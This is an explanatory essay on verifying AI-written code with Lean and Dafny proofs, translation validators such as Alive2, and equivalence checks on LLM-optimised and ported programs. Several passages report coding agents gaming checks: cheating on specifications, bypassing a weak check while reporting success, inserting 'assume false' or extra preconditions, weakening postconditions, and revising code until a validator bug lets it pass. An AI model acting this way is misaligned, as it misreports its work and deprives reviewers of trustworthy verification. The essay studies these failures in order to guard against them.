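Mathematicians recently had to judge an AI-written proof that was much too long to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after four checks:

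1. The statement is right. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the proof matches it.
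4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. They worked from an exported file that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the source could interfere.

The theorem's statement, which takes only a line or two, is that whenever the Riemann zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, the real part of *s* is 1/2, unless *s* is 1 or a negative even number. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also lists the axioms, or unproved assumptions, on which the theorem depends, and they are the three standard ones that most mathematics in Lean uses. One checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer.

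This is a nearly ideal verifiable explanation, since nobody had to rely on Alpöge or the AI. But the volunteers benefited from a short statement whose definitions other people had already checked, and few code changes come with one.

The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives examples that are closer to ordinary software. To understand the statement of one recent AI-written proof, the classification of finite simple groups, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. For about 38 of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result.

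Small mistakes in a formal statement also matter. The post shows a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would soon be noticed. A statement that is too weak is easier to prove than the right one, so trying to prove it would not reveal the mistake.

### The trusted base

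A proof about a program depends on several things that the proof itself does not establish:

| Part of the trusted base | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Specification | It rules out the bugs that matter. |
| Assumptions | The proof uses no unproved claim that the reviewer would reject. |
| Model of the language | Numbers and operations behave in the proof as they do in the program. |
| Solver or proof checker | It never accepts an invalid proof. |
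| Compiler | The running program does what the source code says. |
| Surroundings | The operating system, network and unverified code behave as the proof assumes. |

Specifications can be missing altogether. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a published method in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes a Dafny program that a tool converts to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Verifying these showed, for example, that they would finish, but not that they would return the right answer. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification. The other 3.4% had postconditions that did not refer to one, though some of those may still have been meaningful.

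The researchers' pipeline, VCG, rejects any component whose postcondition has no such reference. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs on one set of Rust problems and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. A postcondition can refer to a definition that is too weak. In one of their examples, the program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returned 0 would meet that specification, and the proof would be valid.

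In *The Prover Is the Judge*, an agent swapped two fields when deriving the keys for an encrypted connection. Every proof still succeeded because no specification covered the order of the fields. The researchers caught the error by testing the program with OpenSSH, a widely used SSH implementation. The two sides completed their opening exchange, but the first encrypted message failed.

Proof tools can find some bad specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that several specifications contradicted each other. These proofs exposed errors that manual review had missed. This method does not catch specifications that are too weak, since those are easy to satisfy.

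An agent can also assume what it was supposed to prove. In Dafny, `assume false` makes everything after it provable, since any conclusion follows from a contradiction. In the midpoint function, `assume lo >= 0` would be harder to notice. The proof would succeed, and callers would no longer have to show that they never pass a negative number. Lean's `sorry` similarly stands in for a missing proof. Breen and colleagues automatically search for such constructs and confirm that the original preconditions and postconditions remain. An extra precondition deserves the same suspicion as a missing postcondition, because the proof then covers fewer inputs.

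These precautions matter in practice. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unfinished in Vero at its highest effort, the grader rejected 14% for cheating. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, an agent bypassed a weak check and reported success.

Reviewers can easily overlook the model of the language that a proof uses. Suppose an agent translates the old and new midpoint lines into Dafny with the type `int`. Dafny can prove, without any precondition, that they always give the same result. The theorem is true in Dafny, where an `int` has no size limit and division by 2 always rounds down, but it is false in C. A reviewer who saw "proved equal for all inputs" would need to know which language the proof was about.

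### When the checker is wrong

Proof checkers are small so that people can examine them thoroughly, but they can still contain bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions, so it would accept a proof of a contradiction. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed.

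The episode led to a dispute about the value of second checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that the main one had missed. He compared using a second checker to towing a spare car that also breaks down. But when OpenAI helped Lean's developers search for more bugs with an AI specialised in security, nanoda caught every kernel bug they found. A false proof has to exploit a bug in each checker, so a second one makes cheating harder, as long as people keep it up to date.

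Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with proofs of their own. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote and verified under close human supervision. Its proof shows that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. A compiler bug could still cause errors, so the developers also made a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler. Breitner, who led the work, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

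The software around a sound proof checker can still misreport its result. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, found a bug in one of Lean's text-handling functions that made the editor display a nonsensical proof as checked. The bug was outside the kernel, which checks the proofs. Running the checker separately on an exported proof, as volunteers did for the Riemann hypothesis, gives some protection against this kind of error.

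### Bugs at the edges of verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the code of three systems that researchers had built with machine-checked proofs. The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, coordinate several computers over a network. The team found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or produced incorrect results.

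Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, according to a passage that Faria (2017) quotes in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. The bugs they found were in the specifications, the verification tools and the shim layer, which is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system. A proof may assume, for instance, that the network software delivers messages in a certain form. If the shim layer does something else, the theorem is still true but does not describe the running system.

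*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), a larger study, supports the same conclusion. The researchers spent three years testing C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code.

One of the compilers the researchers tested was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. The bugs they found in it were in parts the proof did not cover. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the researchers' comment that the "middle-end bugs we found in all other compilers are absent". The middle end rearranges a program to make it faster, and mistakes are common there because the rearrangements are intricate.

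Both studies looked for bugs independently of the proofs, so they are good evidence that verification works where it applies. They also suggest that reviewers of a verified change can largely leave the verified code to the checker and concentrate on the specification, the list of assumptions and the places where verified code interacts with everything else.

### Would reviewers notice a wrong specification?

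None of these studies measured whether people who receive a valid proof still notice when it proves the wrong thing. The closest evidence is the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, in which programmers rejected only 49% of incorrect assertions, but they saw no proofs.

A proof might free reviewers from checking the code, leaving them more time for the specification. Or the word "verified" might make them less careful, as the green ticks may have done in the Magentic-UI study.

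An experiment could separate these effects by giving every participant a code change and a specification, and telling half of them that a checker has accepted a proof. Some changes would contain a planted bug that the specification allows, so the proof would be genuine. The midpoint change would suit this because, with a postcondition that rounds down, it is correct in one program but a bug in another that needs rounding towards zero. Participants would need a description of each program to judge whether the change is correct. Other specifications could have an extra precondition or a hidden assumption.

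The researchers would record the catch rate and the false rejection rate, and ask participants for their reasons. If the proof improved attention, d′ would rise, but if it only made people more trusting, both rates would fall. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 49% to 65%, they would need about 150 independent judgements of defective changes in each group. A third group could also see concrete examples that the specification accepts, which helped people in the experiments with PICK.

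### Keeping proofs up to date

A proof applies to one version of the code, so any later change may require a new proof. In *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol* (2016), Wilcox, Anton and colleagues call repeated verification inevitable. They verified Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent across several servers, and had to organise their proofs with future changes in mind.

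Proofs can be much longer than the code they verify. In the Lean projects tested by Ye and colleagues, GPT-5.5 typically wrote 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof. Agents sometimes broke proofs elsewhere in the project when they rewrote part of a program. Ye and colleagues leave incremental maintenance to future benchmarks, so their success rates don't measure how well agents keep existing proofs working.

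Proofs can also break when nobody changes the code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small audit of the 26 Lean files behind a website. The newest version of Lean could no longer compile two of the files, and it listed an additional axiom for eight theorems whose meaning had not changed. The audit also found 13 statements on the site that went beyond what the files proved.

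With agents, much of this work may take little effort, because a reviewer doesn't have to read the repaired proof. How much is left for the reviewer depends on what changed. If an agent rewrites the midpoint line but leaves its specification alone, a new proof is enough. If another part of the program starts to pass map coordinates, verification fails at the new call, and someone has to decide whether to change the function or the caller. If the agent edits the specification, a person has to review that edit.

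The last case needs particular care because weakening a specification is often the easiest way to make a failed proof succeed. Changing the midpoint's postcondition from an exact value to `lo <= mid && mid <= hi` takes one line, and a reviewer could easily miss it among hundreds of lines of repaired proof. Review tools could show changes to specifications and assumptions separately and leave the rest of the proof to the checker.

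## How translation validation checks a single transformation

A proof of correctness needs a specification, and most code doesn't have one. But if a change should only reorganise code or make it faster, the old code can serve as the specification. Compiler researchers have studied how to check new code against old code in this way since the 1990s. A compiler rewrites a program many times while translating it to machine code, and every rewrite has to preserve what the program does.

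### Checking the output instead of the compiler

In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each run of a compiler with a separate program, the validator, which compares that run's output with its input. This is less ambitious than proving that the compiler translates every program correctly, as CompCert's developers did for its main stages. Pnueli and his colleagues argued that such a proof is extremely hard and tends to freeze the compiler's design, because even a minor revision requires a new proof. A validator avoids this because it compares the two programs "independently of how the output is generated from the input".

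The validator had two parts, an analyser and a very simple proof checker. The analyser read the input and output programs and tried to show that the output correctly implemented the input. If it succeeded, it wrote a detailed proof, which the checker confirmed. If it failed, it produced a counterexample.

### Refinement

The validator needs a definition of "correctly implements". Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that requiring both programs to always behave in the same way is too strict. C leaves some choices open, such as the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, and a compiler may pick any permitted order. A compiler may also remove an error, for example by skipping a division by zero whose result the program never uses.

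Validators therefore check for refinement. For code that gives only one result for each input, the definition is:

*The new code refines the old code if, on every input for which the old code's behaviour is defined, the new code's behaviour is also defined and is the same.*

Behaviour here means everything the rest of the system can observe, including the returned value and the contents of memory. If the old code could do several things on one input, the new code may do any of them but nothing else. Where the old code's behaviour is undefined, the new code may do anything.

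Refinement, unlike equality, has a direction. For list positions, the new midpoint line refines the old one, but the old line does not refine the new one, because for 1,500,000,000 and 2,000,000,000 the old line overflows and the new one gives the right answer. Berger, Briles and colleagues (2025) point out in *Translation Validation for LLVM’s AArch64 Backend* that if every step in a series is a refinement, so is the whole series. A reviewer could therefore check a long refactoring one step at a time.

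### The midpoint change as a solver query

The midpoint line has no branches or loops, so one question to an SMT solver is enough:

```
find       lo, hi   (32-bit signed integers)
such that  lo + hi does not overflow
and        hi - lo overflows,
           or lo + (hi - lo) / 2 overflows,
           or lo + (hi - lo) / 2 differs from (lo + hi) / 2
```

The first condition requires the old line to be defined. The others list the ways in which the new line could then go wrong. The answer depends on the precondition that the reviewer adds:

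| Precondition | A violation the solver can return | Old line | New line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | `lo` = −3, `hi` = 0 | −1 | −2 |
| None | `lo` = −2,147,483,648, `hi` = 2,147,483,647 | 0 | Undefined, because the difference overflows |
| 0 ≤ `lo` | `lo` = 3, `hi` = 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 ≤ `lo` ≤ `hi` | None exists | | |

A solver returns one violation at a time, and it is hard to predict which. A reviewer who gets −3 and 0 can ask again for a pair on which the subtraction overflows. The reviewer can run both versions of the code on either pair, so they don't have to trust the solver.

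The last row covers about 2.3 billion billion pairs of integers. The solver treats each integer as 32 bits and turns the arithmetic into logical rules about those bits. When a partial choice of bits leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies which bits caused it and rules out every pair with those bit values, so it doesn't have to try the pairs one by one.

In about half of the pairs with 0 ≤ `lo` ≤ `hi`, the old sum overflows, so refinement allows the new line to do anything. Even a line that returned 0 in all those cases would pass. The query therefore confirms the agent's claim of "same result" wherever the old line had a defined result, but it does not check the claim "avoids overflow". Checking that claim requires a second query, a search for a pair in the same range on which the new line overflows or differs from the exact midpoint, and no such pair exists.

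The guarantee also depends on the rules of the language. Some compilers have an option that makes signed overflow wrap around. With that option, the old line is defined for all inputs, and the solver would report the inputs 1,500,000,000 and 2,000,000,000 as a violation, even though the agent meant to change that result.

### Matching points and relating variables

Most changes involve branches and loops, so a validator has to break the comparison into pieces. Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, built a validator for GCC, a widely used C compiler, around this method:

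1. Match points in the old program with points in the new one. These include the start, the returns and at least one point in every loop.
2. For each matched pair, state how the variables of the two programs relate there, for example that `lo` has the same value in both. The full list of pairs and relations is called a simulation relation.
3. Find every path that leads from one matched pair to the next, and express what each program does along it as a formula.
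4. Look for values that satisfy the relation at the start of a path and break it at the end, or that send the two programs down paths that don't correspond.

If no such values exist for any path, the relation holds throughout every run, however long, because it is true at the start of each stretch of the run and still true at the end. At the returns, the relation is that both programs give the same result. Necula's validator used its own algebraic rules for the fourth step, while many later tools call an SMT solver.

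Suppose the midpoint line belongs to this search through a sorted list `a` of `n` numbers:

```
lo = 0;  hi = n - 1;
while (lo <= hi) {
    mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2;
    if (a[mid] == key) return mid;
    if (a[mid] < key) lo = mid + 1;
    else hi = mid - 1;
}
return -1;
```

The old version is identical except for the midpoint line. The natural place to match the two is the top of the loop. The relation there is that both versions have the same `lo`, `hi`, `key` and list, and that `lo` is not negative. The validator then has five paths to check:

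| Path | Why the relation survives |
|---|---|
| Start to top of loop | Both versions set `lo` to 0 and `hi` to `n - 1`. |
| Top of loop to `return -1` | Both leave the loop when `lo` exceeds `hi`. |
| Top of loop to `return mid` | Since 0 ≤ `lo` ≤ `hi`, both compute the same `mid`, or the old version overflows and there is nothing to match. |
| Top of loop and back, changing `lo` | Both set `lo` to the same `mid + 1`, which is positive. |
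| Top of loop and back, changing `hi` | Both set `hi` to the same `mid - 1`, and `lo` stays as it was. |

Here the validator proves from the surrounding code that `lo` is never negative, so nobody has to promise it. Without the validator, a reviewer would have to look up and read that code.

The relation can also involve arithmetic. In Necula's main example, a loop stores *g* × *i* + 3 in position *i* of an array. The compiler replaces the multiplication with a running total *r* that starts at 3 and grows by *g* on each iteration. The relation at the top of the loop is *r* = *g* × *i* + 3. It holds at the start, when *i* is 0, and adding *g* to *r* keeps it true when *i* goes up by 1.

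Even this small example relies on undefined behaviour. If the loop ran past the end of the array, it could overwrite *g*, and the two versions would differ. GCC assumes this never happens, and Necula's validator has to make the same assumption or it would reject a legitimate optimisation.

### Two ways to handle loops

The condition that `lo` is not negative is a loop invariant, which lets the check cover any number of repetitions. If the validator had matched only the variables, the check would have failed on the third path with `lo` = −3 and `hi` = 0, a false alarm because the search never reaches that state. Finding the invariant is the difficult part, and no method can always find a suitable relation, just as none can recognise every equivalent mutant.

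Necula's validator guessed the relation from the two versions of the code, without help from the compiler. He ran it while compiling GCC and the Linux kernel. For most optimisations it raised few false alarms, but for some it raised one in about 10% of the compiled functions. It did worst on loop unrolling, in which the compiler copies the body of a loop several times so that the program executes fewer jumps. On a 100-line program known to trigger a bug in unrolling, the validator detected the bug but also raised three false alarms. Changes that reorder the iterations of a loop are harder still to validate, and Zuck, Pnueli and colleagues (2003) developed separate rules for them.

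Alternatively, the validator can use bounded unrolling, which replaces the loop in each program with a fixed number of copies of its body and ignores every run that would need more. The resulting code has no loops, so a solver can handle it without an invariant, but the validator misses any bug that appears only in longer runs. For some loops, a large enough bound can in principle cover every run. The search above never takes more than 31 rounds, because it halves the range each time and a list whose positions are 32-bit integers can't be longer than about two billion entries. A loop that adds up the same list could take two billion rounds, which no practical bound would cover.

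### Letting the author supply the proof

A validator doesn't have to guess what the compiler did if the compiler provides an explanation. In *Credible Compilation*, Rinard (1999) proposed that a compiler produce a proof along with each translated program. A simple checker then reads the original program, the translated program and the proof. This resembles proof-carrying code, but the proof relates the translated program to the original instead of to a safety policy.

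The proof has two parts. In Rinard's example, a program adds `x + y` to a variable `i`, and the compiler replaces `x + y` with 3. The first part shows that `x` is always 1 and `y` always 2 when the program reaches that line. The second part uses this fact to establish a simulation relation between the original and transformed programs. An agent could do the same for the midpoint change by supplying the invariant that `lo` is never negative and the relation at the top of the loop.

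The checker rejects false invariants, as Dafny does, so bad hints can cause it to reject a correct change but not to accept a wrong one. Namjoshi and Zuck (2013) later developed a similar approach in which the compiler generates the relation, which they call a witness, so the validator doesn't have to infer it.

Rinard expected credible compilation to let "mutually untrusting people" work on the same compiler. In *Credible Compilation with Pointers*, Rinard and Marinov observed that developers had to judge a new component by the reputation of whoever wrote it. If each transformation came with a proof, developers could accept a component from anyone and discard any transformation whose proof failed. Rinard and Marinov also predicted that compilers would become buggier, because developers could release them sooner if a checker caught each error as it happened. A team with such a checker could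 likewise accept fast but unreliable work from a coding agent.

### Alive2

The best-known current validator is Alive2, which Lopes, Lee and colleagues built for LLVM (*Alive2*, 2021). Compilers for C, C++, Rust and Swift translate programs into LLVM's intermediate representation, a simple common language, and LLVM then rewrites that code repeatedly to make it faster. Alive2 compares one function before and after a rewrite. According to Lopes and Regehr in *Alive2 Part 1*, the tool either proves refinement or shows a set of inputs on which refinement fails.

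Encoding undefined behaviour takes much of the work. When an addition that must not overflow does overflow, LLVM calls the result *poison*. Poison spreads through later arithmetic, but the program's behaviour becomes undefined only if the program uses the poisoned value in certain ways, such as to choose a branch. Another marker, *undef*, mostly stands for memory the program never filled in. It can take a different value each time the code reads it, so *a* + *a* can be odd when *a* is undef, while 2 × *a* is always even. Alive2 represents all these possibilities with variables that it passes to the solver.

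The validator then checks separately whether the new code is undefined only where the old code was, whether it returns poison only where the old code did, whether the returned values otherwise agree, and whether the memory matches. These small checks are easier for the solver than a single large one, and the one that fails shows the user what kind of mistake to look for.

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's own tests and detected 121 violations. Fifteen came from faults in Alive2 or from tests that are meant to fail when an outside tool runs. The team left out known bugs and reported 47 new ones, 28 of which they and LLVM's developers had fixed by publication. LLVM normally passes these tests, but many of them compare the optimised code with text that a developer wrote in advance, so a test can pass even when both are wrong.

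One of the bugs closely resembles the midpoint change. LLVM rearranged the sum of four 8-bit numbers from *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* to (*a* + *c*) + (*b* + *d*). An 8-bit signed integer can hold values from −128 to 127. With 100, −100, 100 and −100, the original's running total goes from 0 to 100 and back to 0, but the new version first adds 100 + 100, which overflows.

Necula's validator reported a fault whenever it couldn't confirm a change. Lopes and colleagues designed Alive2 to avoid all false alarms, even if that meant missing bugs. If Alive2 can't model a feature exactly, it assumes that the feature could do almost anything. When an apparent violation depends on that assumption, Alive2 names the feature instead of reporting a bug. For loops, it adds a condition that excludes every run longer than the bound.

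To see how many bugs Alive2 misses under this policy, the team tested it on 36 LLVM bugs chosen at random from other people's reports. Alive2 caught 29. It missed five because it assumed that function calls don't change certain local variables, one because the code contained an infinite loop, and one because the bug appeared only after about 65,000 loop iterations.

Many checks also end without an answer. The team compiled five ordinary programs, including the database SQLite and the compression tool gzip, and gave the solver up to a minute per query. The results for all five programs add up as follows:

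| Outcome | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement proved within the bounds | 5,364 | 22% |
| Violation found | 84 | 0.3% |
| Solver ran out of time | 5,472 | 23% |
| Solver ran out of memory | 462 | 2% |
| Code used a feature that Alive2 doesn't support | 12,840 | 53% |

Raising the time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%. A reviewer who uses such a tool has to distinguish "proved within the bounds" from "no violation found", because the second may mean only that the solver stopped without reaching an answer.

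Alive2's results depend on the correctness of Alive2 itself, the part of LLVM that reads in the code, and the SMT solver, Z3. While building Alive2, the team found six bugs in Z3 that could make it give wrong answers. They also had to settle what LLVM's language means. Its manual was vague about how one common instruction treats poison, and different parts of the compiler interpreted it differently, which led to wrongly compiled programs. The work led to eight corrections to the manual.

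LLVM's developers now use Alive2 routinely, and more than 900 entries in the project's issue tracker link to its online version. Berger and colleagues extended Alive2 to the last stage of compilation, which produces machine instructions for the 64-bit ARM processors in most phones. Their tool, arm-tv, found 45 previously unknown bugs. It translates the machine instructions back into LLVM's intermediate representation and uses Alive2 to compare the result with the original.

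In one of them, a function replaced a single entry in a list of 16. If the position was 16 or more, the original code produced a poisoned list, but the machine code wrote to unrelated memory, which an attacker might be able to exploit. The repaired compiler uses the remainder after dividing the position by 16, so the program changes the wrong entry in the list instead. This is still a valid refinement because the original result was poison. Comparing the original code with the machine code on sample inputs could easily miss this bug, because someone would have to try an invalid position and notice the damage elsewhere in memory.

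The bounds remain the main weakness. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) points out that Alive2 checks only particular integer sizes, in addition to the limits on loops and solver time. The paper instead uses Lean, with language models helping to produce the proofs. A Lean proof can cover all integer sizes and any number of loop repetitions. The short argument about even numbers and rounding in the midpoint change also applies to all integer sizes, since it does not depend on the integers being 32 bits.

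### Validators that come with a proof

A validator is also a program and can have bugs. In *Formal Verification of Translation Validators*, Tristan and Leroy used Coq, a proof tool similar to Lean, to prove the validator correct so that reviewers don't have to trust it. Their theorem states that whenever the validator accepts a pair of programs, the second preserves the behaviour of the first. If every output of a compiler must pass such a validator, the compiler is as trustworthy as one that has been proved correct itself. It can be written in any language and use unreliable shortcuts, because the validator rejects incorrect output.

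They built validators for two optimisations that reorder instructions so that a processor can carry out several at once. Each validator runs a block of code with symbols in place of numbers. After `z = x + y` and `t = z * y`, for example, it records *t* as (*x* + *y*) × *y*, where *x* and *y* are the starting values. If every variable ends with the same expression in the original and reordered blocks, the two blocks compute the same thing.

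This comparison alone isn't enough. `x = 1` and `x = x / 0; x = 1` both end by setting `x` to 1, but the second crashes before it gets there. The validators therefore also list every operation in each block that might fail, and require everything on the new block's list to be on the old block's list too.

The Coq development is about 11,000 lines long and took one person-year. The validators caught all the errors that Tristan and Leroy planted in the optimisers, and one they had made by accident. On most of the small test programs, validation took at most a few times as long as the optimisation, but on an encryption program it took about ten times as long.

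Proofs of this kind have since covered harder changes. *Verified validation of Lazy Code Motion* (Tristan and Leroy, 2009) deals with an optimisation that moves calculations across loops. Its validator has to reject any change that moves a possibly failing calculation before a possibly endless loop, because the new program could crash where the old one would have kept running. *A simple, verified validator for software pipelining* (Tristan and Leroy, 2010) deals with an optimisation that overlaps several rounds of a loop. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2018) combined this idea with credible compilation by having LLVM produce a proof for each change and a checker verified in Coq examine it. They found four new bugs in LLVM.

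### An author nobody has to trust

Translation validation assumes that a compiler's output may be wrong, which is also a sensible assumption about a coding agent's changes. The check compares the two versions of the code, so the result does not depend on how the agent arrived at the change.

The agent can still influence the result through the precondition, so someone else has to check the precondition, as with a proof. Where possible, giving the validator the whole function, as in the search example, is safer because the validator then has to derive the condition from the code.

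Validation is also harder for an agent's changes than for a compiler's. A compiler makes a limited range of changes, and Tristan and Leroy could design each validator for the one optimisation it had to check. An agent may rewrite a function in a completely different way, which leaves the validator fewer points to match between the old and new code.

A compiler also doesn't look for weaknesses in the validator. Tristan and Leroy thought it unlikely, though possible, that a bug in the validator would hide a matching bug in the compiler. Their judgment is less reassuring when an agent can see the validator's verdict and keep revising its code until it passes, since the final change may pass only because of a validator bug. A verified validator greatly reduces this risk.

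## Equivalence checks on AI refactoring, optimisation and porting

Refactoring, optimisation (making code faster) and porting (rewriting it in another programming language) should not change a program's behaviour. A checker can therefore compare the old and new code, as compiler validators do, but it has to handle ordinary source code and unanticipated kinds of change.

### Why source code is harder to check

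One solution is to give the model less freedom. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which a language model chooses from a compiler's own list of transformations from those in which it writes new code. Choosing from a list is safe if every transformation on it is valid, but the model can't discover an optimisation that nobody listed. A model that writes the code itself can, but someone has to validate the result.

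Data in memory complicates that check. Programs reach much of their data through pointers, which are memory addresses. Two versions that build the same list will usually store it at different addresses, so the checker has to compare the data instead of the pointers. Programs also call library functions, and someone has to describe what each one does before a checker can analyse it.

Equivalence is harder to define for concurrent programs, which run several threads of instructions at once, because their output can depend on which thread finishes first. The usual definition requires the same output for the same input, so such a program is not even equivalent to itself, as Chaki, Gurfinkel and Strichman (2012) point out. Checking one function at a time is also harder, because other threads can affect what a function does.

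### Comparing two versions of a program

Programmers run regression tests to check that a new version of a program gives the same outputs as the old one on selected inputs. Strichman and Godlin's *Regression Verification* proposed a method that tries to prove this for all inputs. Godlin and Strichman's journal article *Regression verification* gives three reasons why this should be easier than proving a program correct: nobody has to write a specification, the problem splits naturally into smaller ones, and "both versions agree" usually works as a ready-made invariant for loops and recursive functions (functions that call themselves).

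Sayedoff and Strichman (2022), in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls*, explain how their tool, RVT, works:

1. It pairs each old function with its new counterpart and starts with those that call no others.
2. It turns every loop into a recursive function.
3. It replaces calls to functions that it has already proved equivalent with a placeholder. The placeholder may return anything, but it always returns the same result for the same arguments. RVT also replaces a function's calls to itself in this way.
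4. It asks a solver-based checker whether the two function bodies, which no longer contain loops, can return different results for the same input. If they can't, it marks the pair as equivalent and moves on to the functions that call them.

The third step makes this a proof by induction. If the inner calls agree, so do the outer ones. In the search through a sorted list, each round of the loop becomes a call with new values of `lo` and `hi`. If both versions compute the same `mid`, they make the same next call and get the same answer from the placeholder.

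But this rule assumes only that both versions start with equal inputs. It doesn't assume that `lo` is non-negative, so it would fail on −3 and 0, as a compiler validator would without that invariant.

RVT also proves only partial equivalence, which means that the outputs match whenever both versions finish. A new version that runs forever on some input would still pass. The method usually fails when the two functions call themselves with different arguments. Sayedoff and Strichman's method can sometimes align the calls by expanding one of them. But expansion cannot align them if one function adds up a list from the beginning and the other from the end, a change an agent could easily make.

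Lahiri, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2012), in *SymDiff*, describe a tool that works for several languages. It translates programs from languages such as C and C# into Boogie, an intermediate language designed for verification, then checks equivalence and displays differences in behaviour. Hawblitzel, Kawaguchi and colleagues, in *Mutual Summaries*, extended it with contracts that describe two functions together. For the midpoint change, such a contract could state:

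```
if    both versions receive the same lo and hi,
      0 <= lo <= hi, and lo + hi does not overflow
then  both versions return the same mid
```

Ordinary equivalence is the special case where the only condition is that the inputs are equal. These contracts can also cover changes spread across several functions. However, someone has to find the right contract, much as they would have to find an invariant.

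Differential symbolic execution runs both versions of the code with symbols in place of input values. At each branch, it follows both sides and records the condition for taking each one. It then summarises each path through the program by its conditions and result. A solver looks for an input that leads to different results in the two versions.

In the sorted-list search, one path finds the item at the first midpoint, and another raises `lo` once before finding it. The number of paths can grow very quickly, and a loop with no fixed limit has infinitely many, so tools usually stop at some bound. When the method covers every path, it can describe all the inputs on which the code's behaviour changed, whereas a test reveals only one.

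### Checking AI-optimised loops

In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to vectorise 149 short loops from a collection for testing compilers. A vectorised loop uses special processor instructions to handle several list entries at once. Compilers vectorise loops automatically, but they often leave a loop unchanged if one round might depend on another. GPT-4 vectorised some of these loops anyway, and some of its correct versions ran several times as fast as the compilers' code.

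For 24 loops, none of up to 100 attempts passed a comparison on random inputs. The other 125 loops passed, and the researchers then checked them with Alive2, the bounded validator for LLVM. They proved 57 correct and refuted 37, about 30% of the loops that had passed the random tests. The remaining 31 were undecided. In one refuted loop, the original code read from a list only under a certain condition, but the new code always read eight entries. It could therefore read memory that the original never touched, an error the random tests had missed.

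Alive2 settled only 43 of the 125 cases without help. Taneja and colleagues settled another 51 by simplifying the problem, for instance by checking list entries separately when a loop's iterations were independent.

The proofs assume that the lists do not overlap in memory and that the number of rounds is a multiple of the group size, and they check only one round of the vectorised loop. One of the proved loops multiplies the entries of a list by 2, 4, 6 and so on. The published new version processes the entries in groups of eight and has no code for any left over, so with 13 entries it would never compute the last five results. The validator accepted it because the assumptions exclude lists of that length. A reviewer who saw only "proved equivalent" would have no reason to ask about the assumptions.

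### Checking ports to Rust

Many organisations want to port old C programs to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. In *RustAssure*, Bai and Palit (2025) had GPT-4o port 176 functions from five C code bases, and 158 of the ports compiled. Their tool runs each C function and its Rust port with symbolic inputs, turns the results into graphs and compares them. The graphs matched for 72% of the ports that compiled.

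Two formulas can look different but mean the same thing, so a mismatch in this comparison is only a reason to look more closely. The comparison did help find real bugs. For example, given invalid text, one C function returned the first byte, but the Rust version returned a half-decoded value. The library's own tests never checked that value.

In *Heimdall*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) used a model to port eBPF programs, which are small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. The kernel accepts only programs whose loops are bounded, so a tool can often follow every path. A solver then checks whether the original and the port can return different values, store different data or send different events. If it finds a counterexample, the system sends it back to the model, which revises its code. The researchers proved 109 of 115 ports equivalent to the originals and partly proved three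 others. The remaining three were too complex for the tool to finish. Because of the revisions, no port was left with a known difference.

A counterexample shows that two programs differ, but not which one is wrong. In nine cases the original was wrong, and developers have since fixed eight of those bugs. One C program was supposed to copy a 16-byte command name but passed the size of a pointer, 8 bytes, which cut long names short. Reproducing that behaviour in Rust would have preserved the bug. A language model decides which version is wrong, and if it picks the original, the process stops so that a developer can look.

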